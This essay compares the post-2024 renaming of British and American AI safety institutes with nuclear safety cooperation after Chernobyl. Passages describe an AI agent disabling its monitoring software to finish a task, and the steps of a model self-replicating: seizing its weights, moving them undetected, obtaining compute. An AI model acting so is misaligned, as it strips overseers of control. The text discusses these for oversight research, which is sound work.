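# The renaming of government AI safety institutes after 2024, and the comparison with nuclear safety after Chernobyl

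## What the institutes were founded to do, and the difference between safety and security

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed, and a year later ten institutes and offices formed an international network. Most of the prominent names have since changed. The British body became a "security" institute in February 2025. The American one dropped "safety" from its name that June, the network later did the same, and the American body took a third name in the autumn of 2026. Nuclear power offers a comparison. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, governments that had treated reactor accidents as state secrets began to share technical information about them. The worry is that governments are now becoming less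 open about AI.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

The institutes came out of a British government summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed there that AI "poses significant risks", according to a later progress report by the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the start of the UK institute to 2 November, when ministers turned an existing research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body. According to the Cliffipedia entry *AI Safety Institute*, the United States created its own institute during the same summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

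The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out why ministers founded the institute. According to the paper, most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them. The companies had no common standard of quality, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Ministers wanted a tester free of commercial pressure. They also argued that universities and private laboratories could not run some of the tests, because these bear on national security and require "very sensitive knowledge". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

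The institute would therefore test models, do its own research, and pass information between companies, researchers and governments. The tests were to cover misuse (such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons), harm to society such as bias and psychological damage, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what a system does. Part of the research was on testing itself, because the methods were immature. A model may have an ability that an evaluator fails to draw out, and the policy paper listed this underestimation among the problems the institute should work on.

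Ministers gave the institute money but very little authority. The Taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade if the need persisted. The institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe, its evaluations had no pass mark, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its access to models depended on a pledge that the leading companies had made to the Taskforce, which the government hoped they would extend to the institute.

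The American arrangement is similar. NIST's current page for the US center, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes "voluntary agreements" with developers as the basis for testing. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) explains the weakness of such agreements. A company may withhold information if no law compels it to share, and an institute may not know what to ask for. An institute that is careless with a company's trade secrets also risks losing the company's cooperation. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can use the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Other institutes have to rely on persuasion, through what they tell ministers and developers and the testing methods that others adopt.

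Ministers at Bletchley also expected the institute's findings to lay the groundwork for "technically grounded international governance". They compared some of the channels they had in mind, such as procedures for reporting harms and sharing information between governments, with those already used in cybersecurity, food safety and nuclear power. A year later, on 21 November 2024, representatives of ten bodies met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not a member. The founders called their institutes "technical organisations" and planned to cooperate on research, testing, interpreting test results and bringing in countries with less expertise.

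### The changes of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, as he told the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first American change in *Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute* (US Department of Commerce, 2025). *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (MLex, 2025) gives the date of the official statement on the Network's renaming. *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) reports that NIST also renamed the consortium of outside organisations that works with it.

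The exact date of the American center's latest name change is not public. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. The center's new name appeared two weeks later in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

| Date | Body | Earlier name | New name |
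|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US center | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 8 December 2025 | The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| By 29 May 2026 | NIST's consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |
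| By 12 October 2026 | US center | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

### Safety, security and intent

English speakers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety is protection against unintended harm, such as accidents and system failures, while security is protection against intended harm, such as attack, theft and misuse. An airline inspects its engines for safety and screens luggage for security. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit firm that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, makes the same distinction in a set of slides on AI incidents. It counts discrimination, user error and unauthorized decisions as unintentional, and hidden backdoors and poisoned training data as intentional.

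"Security" also refers more loosely to the work of defence and intelligence agencies. In this sense, a subject belongs to security because of who handles it and how much they may disclose, whatever the cause of the harm. People arguing over the renamings often switch between the two meanings.

The British government began with different definitions. Its 2023 policy paper defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, which could be "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security as the protection of AI systems against attack, theft and leaks. Both were in the institute's scope. Security was thus a fairly narrow field, close to ordinary cybersecurity, while safety covered nearly everything else, including misuse, so "safety" in a British document from 2023 does not refer only to accidents.

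Three cases show how far the definition by intent can carry.

Suppose an untrained person wants to make a chemical weapon, and a model's answers get him past the steps at which he would have failed. He means harm, so this is a matter of security. Yet in 2023 the British government classed the danger under AI safety and listed it first among the things to test. Fifteen months later, in February 2025, Kyle cited the same danger, chemical and biological weapons, to explain why "security" suited the institute better. Under either label, the tester's job is to measure how much a model adds to what a novice could do without it, which specialists call "uplift". NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring it. The remedy lies largely with the developer, who trains the model to refuse and filters its answers. A gap in those safeguards is a fault that nobody at the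 company intended, so the engineers' problem is much more like one of safety, even though the police have a security problem.

The next case is a model that acts against its operator's wishes. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to reorganise its files, and the agent switches off the monitoring software that was slowing it down. No person wanted this, so it counts as a failure of safety. In-Q-Tel's scheme classifies it the same way, listing unauthorized decisions as unintentional, and the British policy paper of 2023 described loss of control as a kind of accident. But the defences look like security. An engineer who expects such behaviour limits the agent's permissions, records what it does and isolates it from important systems, much as a bank guards against a dishonest employee. The engineer can do all of this without settling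 the philosophical question of whether the agent "intends" anything.

British policy now treats this case as a matter of both safety and security. In October 2026, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. They also set the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK institute to work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers have yet to settle the details with Parliament and the operators of the services. If the changes go ahead, a cybersecurity law will cover a harm that can occur without an attacker.

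The last case is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. Theft is deliberate, so it is a security matter under every definition given so far, including the narrow British one of 2023. Preventing it can also improve safety. Thurnherr points out that weights in the hands of malicious groups raise the risk of misuse and potentially of accidents too, assuming such groups are unlikely to follow safety protocols.

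A stolen model is both a safety and a security problem because one kind of harm leads to the other. A disobedient model is also both, because the harm is unintended but officials and engineers fight it with security tools. A novice who uses a model to make a weapon is a security problem if the test is intent, and both under the British usage of 2023. An institute could work on all three under either name, though whether a security institute covered disobedient models would depend on how broadly its managers read "security".

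Other harms are safety problems but not security problems. When a hiring model discriminates against older applicants, or a chatbot worsens a user's distress, there is usually no adversary and nothing for an intelligence agency to do. The British policy paper classed such harms as "societal impacts", one of its four areas for testing. If replacing "safety" with "security" does narrow an institute's work, work on these harms is likely to shrink first.

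### One word in French and Chinese

The choice between the two words is partly a peculiarity of English. French uses *sécurité* for both road safety (*sécurité routière*) and national security (*sécurité nationale*), and Chinese uses *anquan* for both food safety and national security. French also has the word *sûreté*, which in the nuclear field means the prevention of accidents. But the two French words do not match the English pair, because French law uses *sécurité nucléaire* for a wider category that includes both accidents and malicious acts.

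France created an AI body on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the British renaming, and called it the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. Wikiwand's English encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* translates the name as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, while Thurnherr counts the body as a French "AI Safety Institute". Both translations are defensible, and neither is evidence of what the institute does. Canada's institute, created in November 2024, uses "safety" in its English name and *sécurité* in its French one.

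Several countries besides Canada use "safety" in their institutes' English names. Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose such names in 2024, and Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the term. Only the British and American institutes, and the Network to which both belong, have moved away from "safety", but the leading Western AI companies are based in those two countries.

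### When an issue becomes a matter of security

A government can rename an institute without changing how it treats the institute's subject. International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for a change in treatment, in which an issue is presented as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the term in his essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He proposed treating security as something people do with words. On this view, an official who calls an issue a security matter claims a right to use extraordinary means against it.

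Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security* (1998). Their account has four main parts: a speaker who declares the threat, an object whose survival is supposedly at stake, an audience that has to accept the claim, and an exceptional measure that breaks the rules the speaker would normally have to follow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the American nation and its way of life. Congress accepted the argument and within seven weeks passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance. Buzan and his colleagues call an attempt to securitize a threat a "securitizing move", and it succeeds only if the audience accepts it. In their account, a government can securitize a threat whether it is real or imaginary.

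This sets a fairly high bar. Fraud is a security matter if intent is the test, but police investigate it every day without suspending ordinary rules. An institute that studies AI-assisted fraud has not securitized anything by adding "security" to its name. To show that a government has securitized AI, one would have to find a claim that survival is at stake, an audience that accepted it, and a measure that would otherwise have been unacceptable, such as withholding test results that officials used to publish.

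The reverse process is desecuritization, in which an issue is no longer handled through exceptional measures and returns to ordinary politics or technical work. West Germany's policy towards the East in the early 1970s is a standard example. Chancellor Willy Brandt's government still regarded the Soviet bloc as a military danger, but it handled more and more of the relationship, including travel and transit between the two German states, through treaties and routine negotiation.

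Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012) added a third possibility, which is to "riskify" an issue, or treat it as a lasting risk that calls for precaution and long-term management. In his account, a threat comes from something that can do harm directly, and the response is to defend against it or defeat it. A risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, and it has no enemy to defeat. Corry wrote about climate change, and Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 illustrates the approach. It commits governments to a series of five-year limits on emissions, without naming an adversary or declaring a state of emergency.

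The institutes of 2023 look more like Corry's third possibility than like securitization. Their founders warned of grave dangers, including loss of human control, and responded with a standing programme of tests, research and published methods. If that description is right, the new names alone are not enough to establish a move towards securitization. There would also have to be changes in the institutes' tasks, their partners and what they withhold.

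Did the institutes change what they do and whom they share it with when they were renamed, or did governments mainly change how they present the same work? And is AI governance moving away from shared technical work and towards state secrecy, the opposite direction to nuclear safety after Chernobyl?

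## How nuclear safety became a subject of international cooperation after Chernobyl

Governments on both sides of the Cold War had hidden information about nuclear accidents. After a reactor fire at Windscale in England in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report. A tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals the same year, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. By the 1980s the West had become more open. A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had led to public inquiries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, had begun sending safety teams to plants whose governments invited them. The Soviet Union was still much more secretive, and it changed the most after 1986.

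### Secrecy before the accident

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a water-cooled Soviet design with a graphite core. It came from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Warnings about the plant went to party leaders and the KGB, the Soviet security service, and stayed secret.

The warnings were quite specific. In *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the Communist Party's Central Committee about misaligned foundation pillars and gaps in the concrete. In September 1982 a fuel channel in the plant's first reactor broke during a trial run. The next day, Vakulenko's *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop of Chernobyl* (1982) told Moscow that there had been no serious contamination inside the plant. According to Rappler, Ukraine's security service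 has since said that radiation did escape that year and that the KGB covered it up "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". Eight months after the channel broke, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (1983), by another KGB officer, Samoilov, listed the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants as the most dangerous in the country, partly because engineers could not practically fit a protective shell around an RBMK reactor.

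Secrecy also kept the plants' own staff from learning about earlier accidents. In 1975, an RBMK reactor at Leningrad had an accident that some experts later saw as a forerunner of Chernobyl. After the Chernobyl explosion, Viktor Bryukhanov, who had run the plant since 1970, told Soviet leaders that he had never heard of the Leningrad accident.

But openness alone would probably not have fixed the RBMK's emergency rods, because information about their fault did circulate and had little effect. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that the rods, which should stop the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants, recommended precautions and promised to correct the fault, but he made no changes and the plants did not adopt the precautions. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), there was a widespread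 view that the conditions in which this could happen would never arise. The Soviet Union also lacked an independent regulator with the power to insist on changes.

### Detection in Sweden

The outside world learned of the accident from Swedish instruments. At about 10 a.m. on Monday 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, the Swedish radiation authority heard that monitors at the gates of the Forsmark nuclear plant had sounded an alarm as employees were leaving. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings. A research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast then reported high readings, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had high readings too (Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, *Chernobyl*, 1986).

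At 12.15 p.m. the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air samplers. Its scientists analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station. The proportions of radioactive substances on it showed that a reactor had failed, and weather data traced the air back over the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl. The institute had designed the network for security purposes, to check whether countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests, but Sweden had now used it to identify a safety failure.

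Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time magazine. At 9 p.m. a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) describes a CIA memorandum showing that the agency first heard of the accident from Sweden that day.

The secrecy had left even the Soviet leadership short of information. At a July meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev asked why Moscow had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. The head of the weather service answered that the Ukrainian government had received a report on the morning of the accident. The party leader in neighbouring Belarus, which lay under the cloud, said his republic had received nothing.

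### What Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting

In early May, the leaders of seven industrial democracies issued a statement asking the Soviet government to explain the cause of the accident and calling for wider IAEA rules on sharing information (National Security Archive, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2019). On 9 May, the Soviet government told Hans Blix, the agency's director general, that it was willing to provide information. Its experts presented their account to foreign specialists in Vienna from 25 to 29 August.

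The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then spent a week writing up the meeting. The resulting *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, praised the "frank and open" Soviet presentation. Much of that praise was fair, because the Soviet experts described the sequence of events, estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, and admitted that the reactor, an RBMK, had a dangerous property known as a positive void coefficient. In an RBMK, graphite sustains the chain reaction by slowing the neutrons, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. When the water boils into steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction speeds up, which makes more steam and speeds up the reaction further.

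They left out the fault in the emergency rods. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. An emergency shutdown lowered the rod, and the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The full descent took 18 seconds. On the night of the accident the operators had raised almost all the rods, and the reactor exploded within seconds of the command to shut it down.

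On 3 July, nearly eight weeks before the Vienna meeting, Boris Shcherbina, the chairman of the government's commission of inquiry, told the Politburo that the control rods could increase the reaction as they began to enter the core. The minutes, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), also record his experts' warning that an international inspection would make the RBMK reactor an outcast. The Soviet working paper for Vienna, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), drew on the same commission's conclusions. The published excerpts of the minutes record no order to conceal the fault, but Soviet officials plainly had a reason to conceal it.

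INSAG accepted the Soviet experts' explanation of the accident as plausible and did not look for another. Its report, INSAG-1, put most of the blame on the operators. The group had prepared it jointly with the Soviet experts, and the IAEA described it as an "agreed report". Six years later the group issued a revision, INSAG-7, which drew on further analysis and two later Soviet inquiries. It found that several of the operators' supposed violations had not been violations.

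| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system | The operators broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did; it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the blocking at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
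| Leaving too few rods in the core | The operators broke the minimum | They did, but probably did not know the figure during the test or why it mattered |
| The emergency rods | They could not act fast enough | They probably made the power surge worse |

INSAG-7 still criticized the operators' judgment, above all their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, continued to dispute the revised account of the cooling water.

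The omission made the first Soviet account only a partial disclosure, but the technical data shared with it helped outside analysts find what was missing. Soviet experts had given their foreign colleagues figures on the power level, rod positions and water flow, which allowed much more checking than a statement alone would have. Some analysts put the figures into their own models and could not easily reproduce the surge the Soviet side had described, so they looked for a further cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts confirmed the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987.

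Soviet citizens waited longer than foreign engineers for information about the accident. Secret minutes from 8 May 1986, the day before Blix's talks in Moscow, recorded that the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold. The journalist and parliamentarian Alla Yaroshinskaya did not obtain the minutes until 1991. In 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that people abroad knew more about the disaster than the Soviet public did. The eventual candour had other causes besides the accident. Gorbachev was already promoting *glasnost*, a policy of greater openness, and the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time INSAG-7 appeared.

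### The conventions of September 1986

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two treaties. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, came into force a month later. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state must then notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected.

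The treaty requires the state to give notice "forthwith", with no deadline in hours, and to say what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly share any information it has that could help others limit the harm, such as the probable cause, the make-up and height of the release, the weather, and the protective measures it is taking. Every member names a contact point that the IAEA can reach at any time. Under these rules, the Soviet Union would have had to warn Sweden as soon as it realised that the cloud might reach Swedish territory.

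The state where an accident happens decides whether the release is large enough to matter abroad, which is a weakness. In autumn 2017, laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no country gave notice of an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger health in the countries that detected them, so Russia could argue that it had nothing to report even if the material was its own.

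The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), allows a state to ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. Other members must promptly decide what they can offer, but they do not have to offer anything. The state that asks keeps overall control of the work within its borders. The treaty also sets rules on costs, legal claims and the immunity of foreign staff, all of which could otherwise delay a rescue team.

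Neither treaty contains penalties. A state that believes another has broken the rules can ask for consultations and then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of those procedures, as China and the United States did. However, a state that breaks the notification treaty risks political damage, because its neighbours may well find out from their own instruments.

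The IAEA also asked for an extra $2 million on a budget of $6 million, and for about 15 new professional posts, according to a note of one of its meetings released by the UK government. In May 1989, plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults like the one Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, had never heard about.

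### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 treaties dealt with accidents that had already begun. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994 and in force since October 1996, aims to prevent accidents. Its members must have a safety law, a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, regular safety assessments and emergency plans. The treaty states these duties in general terms and leaves detailed technical standards to each country.

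Every three years or so, each member reports on how it meets its duties and sends the report to the others several months before a meeting in Vienna. Any member can put written questions about any report. If a country runs an old reactor with a single emergency pump, for example, a neighbour may ask what happens if the pump fails, when engineers last tested it, and whether the regulator can order a second one. The country answers in writing, then presents its report to a group of other members, who question its officials in person. The group records what the country does well and what it still has to improve, and the country has to explain its progress at the next meeting.

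The debates are confidential so that officials can admit problems more freely, but the members publish a summary of each meeting. Many countries also publish their national reports, some with the questions and answers.

Members who fall short face no fines or compulsory inspections. Governments regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility, and the treaty's preamble states this. Strict rules might also have kept out the states whose reactors caused the most concern. These states were mainly in the former Soviet bloc, and many lacked the money to replace the reactors quickly. The treaty does tell members to upgrade unsafe plants or close them, but they may consider their energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting a closure date.

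Peer review between countries has a limited effect on nuclear safety. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000 after long bargaining with Western governments over aid. Lithuania shut its two reactors at Ignalina in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made it a condition of membership. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to upgrade older plants towards the standards for new ones. The proposal did not win enough support, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

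Still, much had changed since the early 1980s. In the year to July 1992, the IAEA sent teams to examine safety failures at Kursk and Chernobyl, according to its *Status Report on the Assessment of Safety Significant Events Team (ASSET) Missions* (1992). Nine years earlier, both plants had been on the KGB's secret list of the most dangerous plants.

### Weapons and military facilities

The notification convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on naval submarines, as well as fuel plants, waste stores and the radioactive power sources on spacecraft. Under a separate article, states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The five recognised nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States) voluntarily declared that they would report accidents with weapons too.

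On 3 October 1986, a week after states adopted the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, an explosion crippled a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine in the Atlantic. Gorbachev's government told Washington about it the next day, before the submarine sank. Russia was much less open in August 2019, when an explosion during a weapons test near the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. Officials gave changing accounts of what had happened, and several Russian stations in the international network for detecting nuclear tests stopped sending data.

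The Convention on Nuclear Safety is narrower still, covering only civil power plants on land. A companion treaty of 1997 set up similar reviews for spent fuel and radioactive waste, but it excludes military material unless a government chooses to include it or transfers it permanently to civil use. Desecuritization therefore extended to civil power plants but largely not to weapons programmes.

### A separate regime for nuclear security

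Governments had also begun making rules against theft and sabotage before Chernobyl. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and came into force in February 1987. It requires states to guard civil nuclear material during international transport, make its theft a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects. It left each government to decide how to protect power plants and any material not in international transport.

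After the attacks of 11 September 2001, that gap looked more serious. In July 2005 the members agreed to an amendment that extends the duty to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and makes sabotage a crime. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and did not take effect until May 2016, whereas the notification convention had needed only three states.

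President Barack Obama tried to speed up cooperation. In 2009 he called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security" and invited other leaders to a summit in Washington the next year. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, though Russia stayed away from the last one. Leaders brought voluntary pledges, and several countries gave up stocks of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. Ukraine shipped out the last of its stock in 2012. Obama's language was close to a securitizing move, but most of the measures were routine, such as better guards, fuller inventories and shipments of material. Rivals even shared some protective technology.

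Nuclear security rules allow more secrecy than safety rules do. Members of the physical protection convention do not have to reveal anything that would endanger their own security or the protection of nuclear material. The IAEA usually publishes reports from its safety missions to power plants, which helps engineers elsewhere check their own equipment for the same faults. It keeps reports from its physical protection missions confidential, since details of a weakness could help a thief.

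In practice, nuclear safety and nuclear security overlap. Doors that workers can open quickly in a fire are safer, but a guard wants them locked. Plans of a cooling system can help independent experts find faults and also help a saboteur choose a target. Security concerns can make safety work less open again, as when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its website offline in October 2001 and withdrew some documents about power plants. But the peer reviews continued, and safety and security remained separate regimes with many of the same members.

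### Features to compare with AI

A comparison with AI does not require the two technologies to be alike. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that differences can be instructive too, although critics doubt how far the analogy extends. The post-Chernobyl path has seven features that one can look for in AI governance:

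- Outsiders could detect a serious accident with their own instruments.
- States had a duty to report certain accidents promptly to named recipients.
- Independent experts received enough technical data to challenge the official account.
- Governments questioned one another's safety arrangements at regular meetings.
- Operators exchanged information about faults across borders.
- Weapons programmes stayed largely outside the shared system.
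- Security had its own treaties and stricter confidentiality, and did not replace the work on safety.

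## The view that the British institute changed its name and not its work

British ministers have maintained since February 2025 that the UK institute does the same work under its new name. This is mostly true of its research. The institute studied weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control before the renaming and still does, and it has since added work on how AI affects society. The claim is less true of its partners, because ministers brought the institute closer to the police, defence and intelligence services. They also ruled out work on bias, which had been part of its founding remit.

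### The government's case

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". The staff were scientists who studied whether AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or attack a computer network, and how it might undermine human control. They did not police free speech or decide what counted as discrimination. He pointed to the institute's test results. In 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined.

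Kyle also argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so work on security would help growth. He assured companies that the tests would not keep their products off the market.

Kyle said in the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that its focus "from the start has been on security". On 24 February, Kyle (2025) gave Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, similar reasons. In a written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

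The wording changed slightly in those ten days. In the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". In the statement to Parliament, they "will continue to be a driving principle", which implies that the approach had not changed. Kyle may have worded each version for its audience, since the defence officials in Munich were more likely than members of Parliament to welcome a new direction.

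If "security" means protection against deliberate harm, it fits nearly everything on Kyle's list except loss of control. He told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". So he kept the most serious safety problem in the institute's remit when he removed "safety" from its name.

Parts of the speech come close to a securitizing move. Kyle described AI as a risk to the British people, "their way of life", and the country's sovereignty and stability. But the measures he announced were a new research team, some partnerships and more tests, none of which broke ordinary rules. Kyle had also told the institute to test models from any country. The closest he came to an exceptional measure was saying that the government could not discuss those results in public but would share them with allies.

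### What ministers added and what they ruled out

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It studies whether AI helps people commit crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, describes an early test. Staff and government partners wrote requests, some openly harmful and others ambiguous, for technical help with crimes. They reworded the requests many times, put them to several models, and used another model to grade each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. If a model gave many substantial answers, its developer had probably not trained it well to refuse such requests.

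A test like this measures whether a model complies but not how much uplift it gives, since a fraudster may get a full answer and still learn nothing he could not have found with a search engine. The team therefore planned to compare people using a model with people using only the internet, and to grade each group's work against criteria written by specialists.

Kyle also announced work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, on scientific abilities with both peaceful and military uses. The institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Hogarth spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community, so some of these ties evidently existed already. They changed who helped to choose the institute's questions and who saw the answers first more than they changed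 what it studied.

Kyle declared free speech and bias out of scope. Free speech had never been one of the institute's testing areas, and he probably excluded it to answer critics, many of them American, who associated AI safety with censorship. The 2023 policy paper, however, had named bias as one of the harms to society that the institute should test for.

Bias was never a large part of the institute's work. Its tests for bias in early 2024 included an experiment on whether a language model gave young people different career advice according to their class and sex. But when it published its first results on five leading models that May, it reported on chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, AI agents and safeguards, with no section on bias. The government was right that bias had not been central, but less justified in saying that the institute's priorities had always been the same, because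 the founders had chosen bias as a subject and Kyle removed it.

The work on bias did not move to an equivalent body either. Kyle told Onwurah that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that a system does what its supplier claims. Both can help an employer who is buying a hiring tool, but neither gives the government a team that examines the leading companies' newest models for bias before release.

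### The research before and after

The 2023 policy paper had four areas for testing. The later agenda has eleven research areas, nine of which fit under the original four. The other two, on the science of evaluation and on drawing out a model's full abilities, improve the tests themselves.

| Area in the 2023 policy paper | Areas in the agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse |
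| Harm to society | Societal resilience; human influence |
| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems; control; alignment |

Safeguard analysis is mostly about people who try to defeat a model's protections, so four of the eleven areas deal mainly with misuse or attack. Three deal with loss of control and two with effects on society. The count is crude, because one area may have five researchers and another fifty. Still, a security institute in the narrow sense would have had little reason to include alignment.

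The work on loss of control is substantial. The autonomous systems team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong to cause it. If the disaster is a model copying itself across the internet beyond anyone's reach, the model would have to get hold of its own weights, move them undetected, and obtain computers to run on. The team breaks each step into smaller abilities and tests them separately. Its self-replication test set has 50 tasks.

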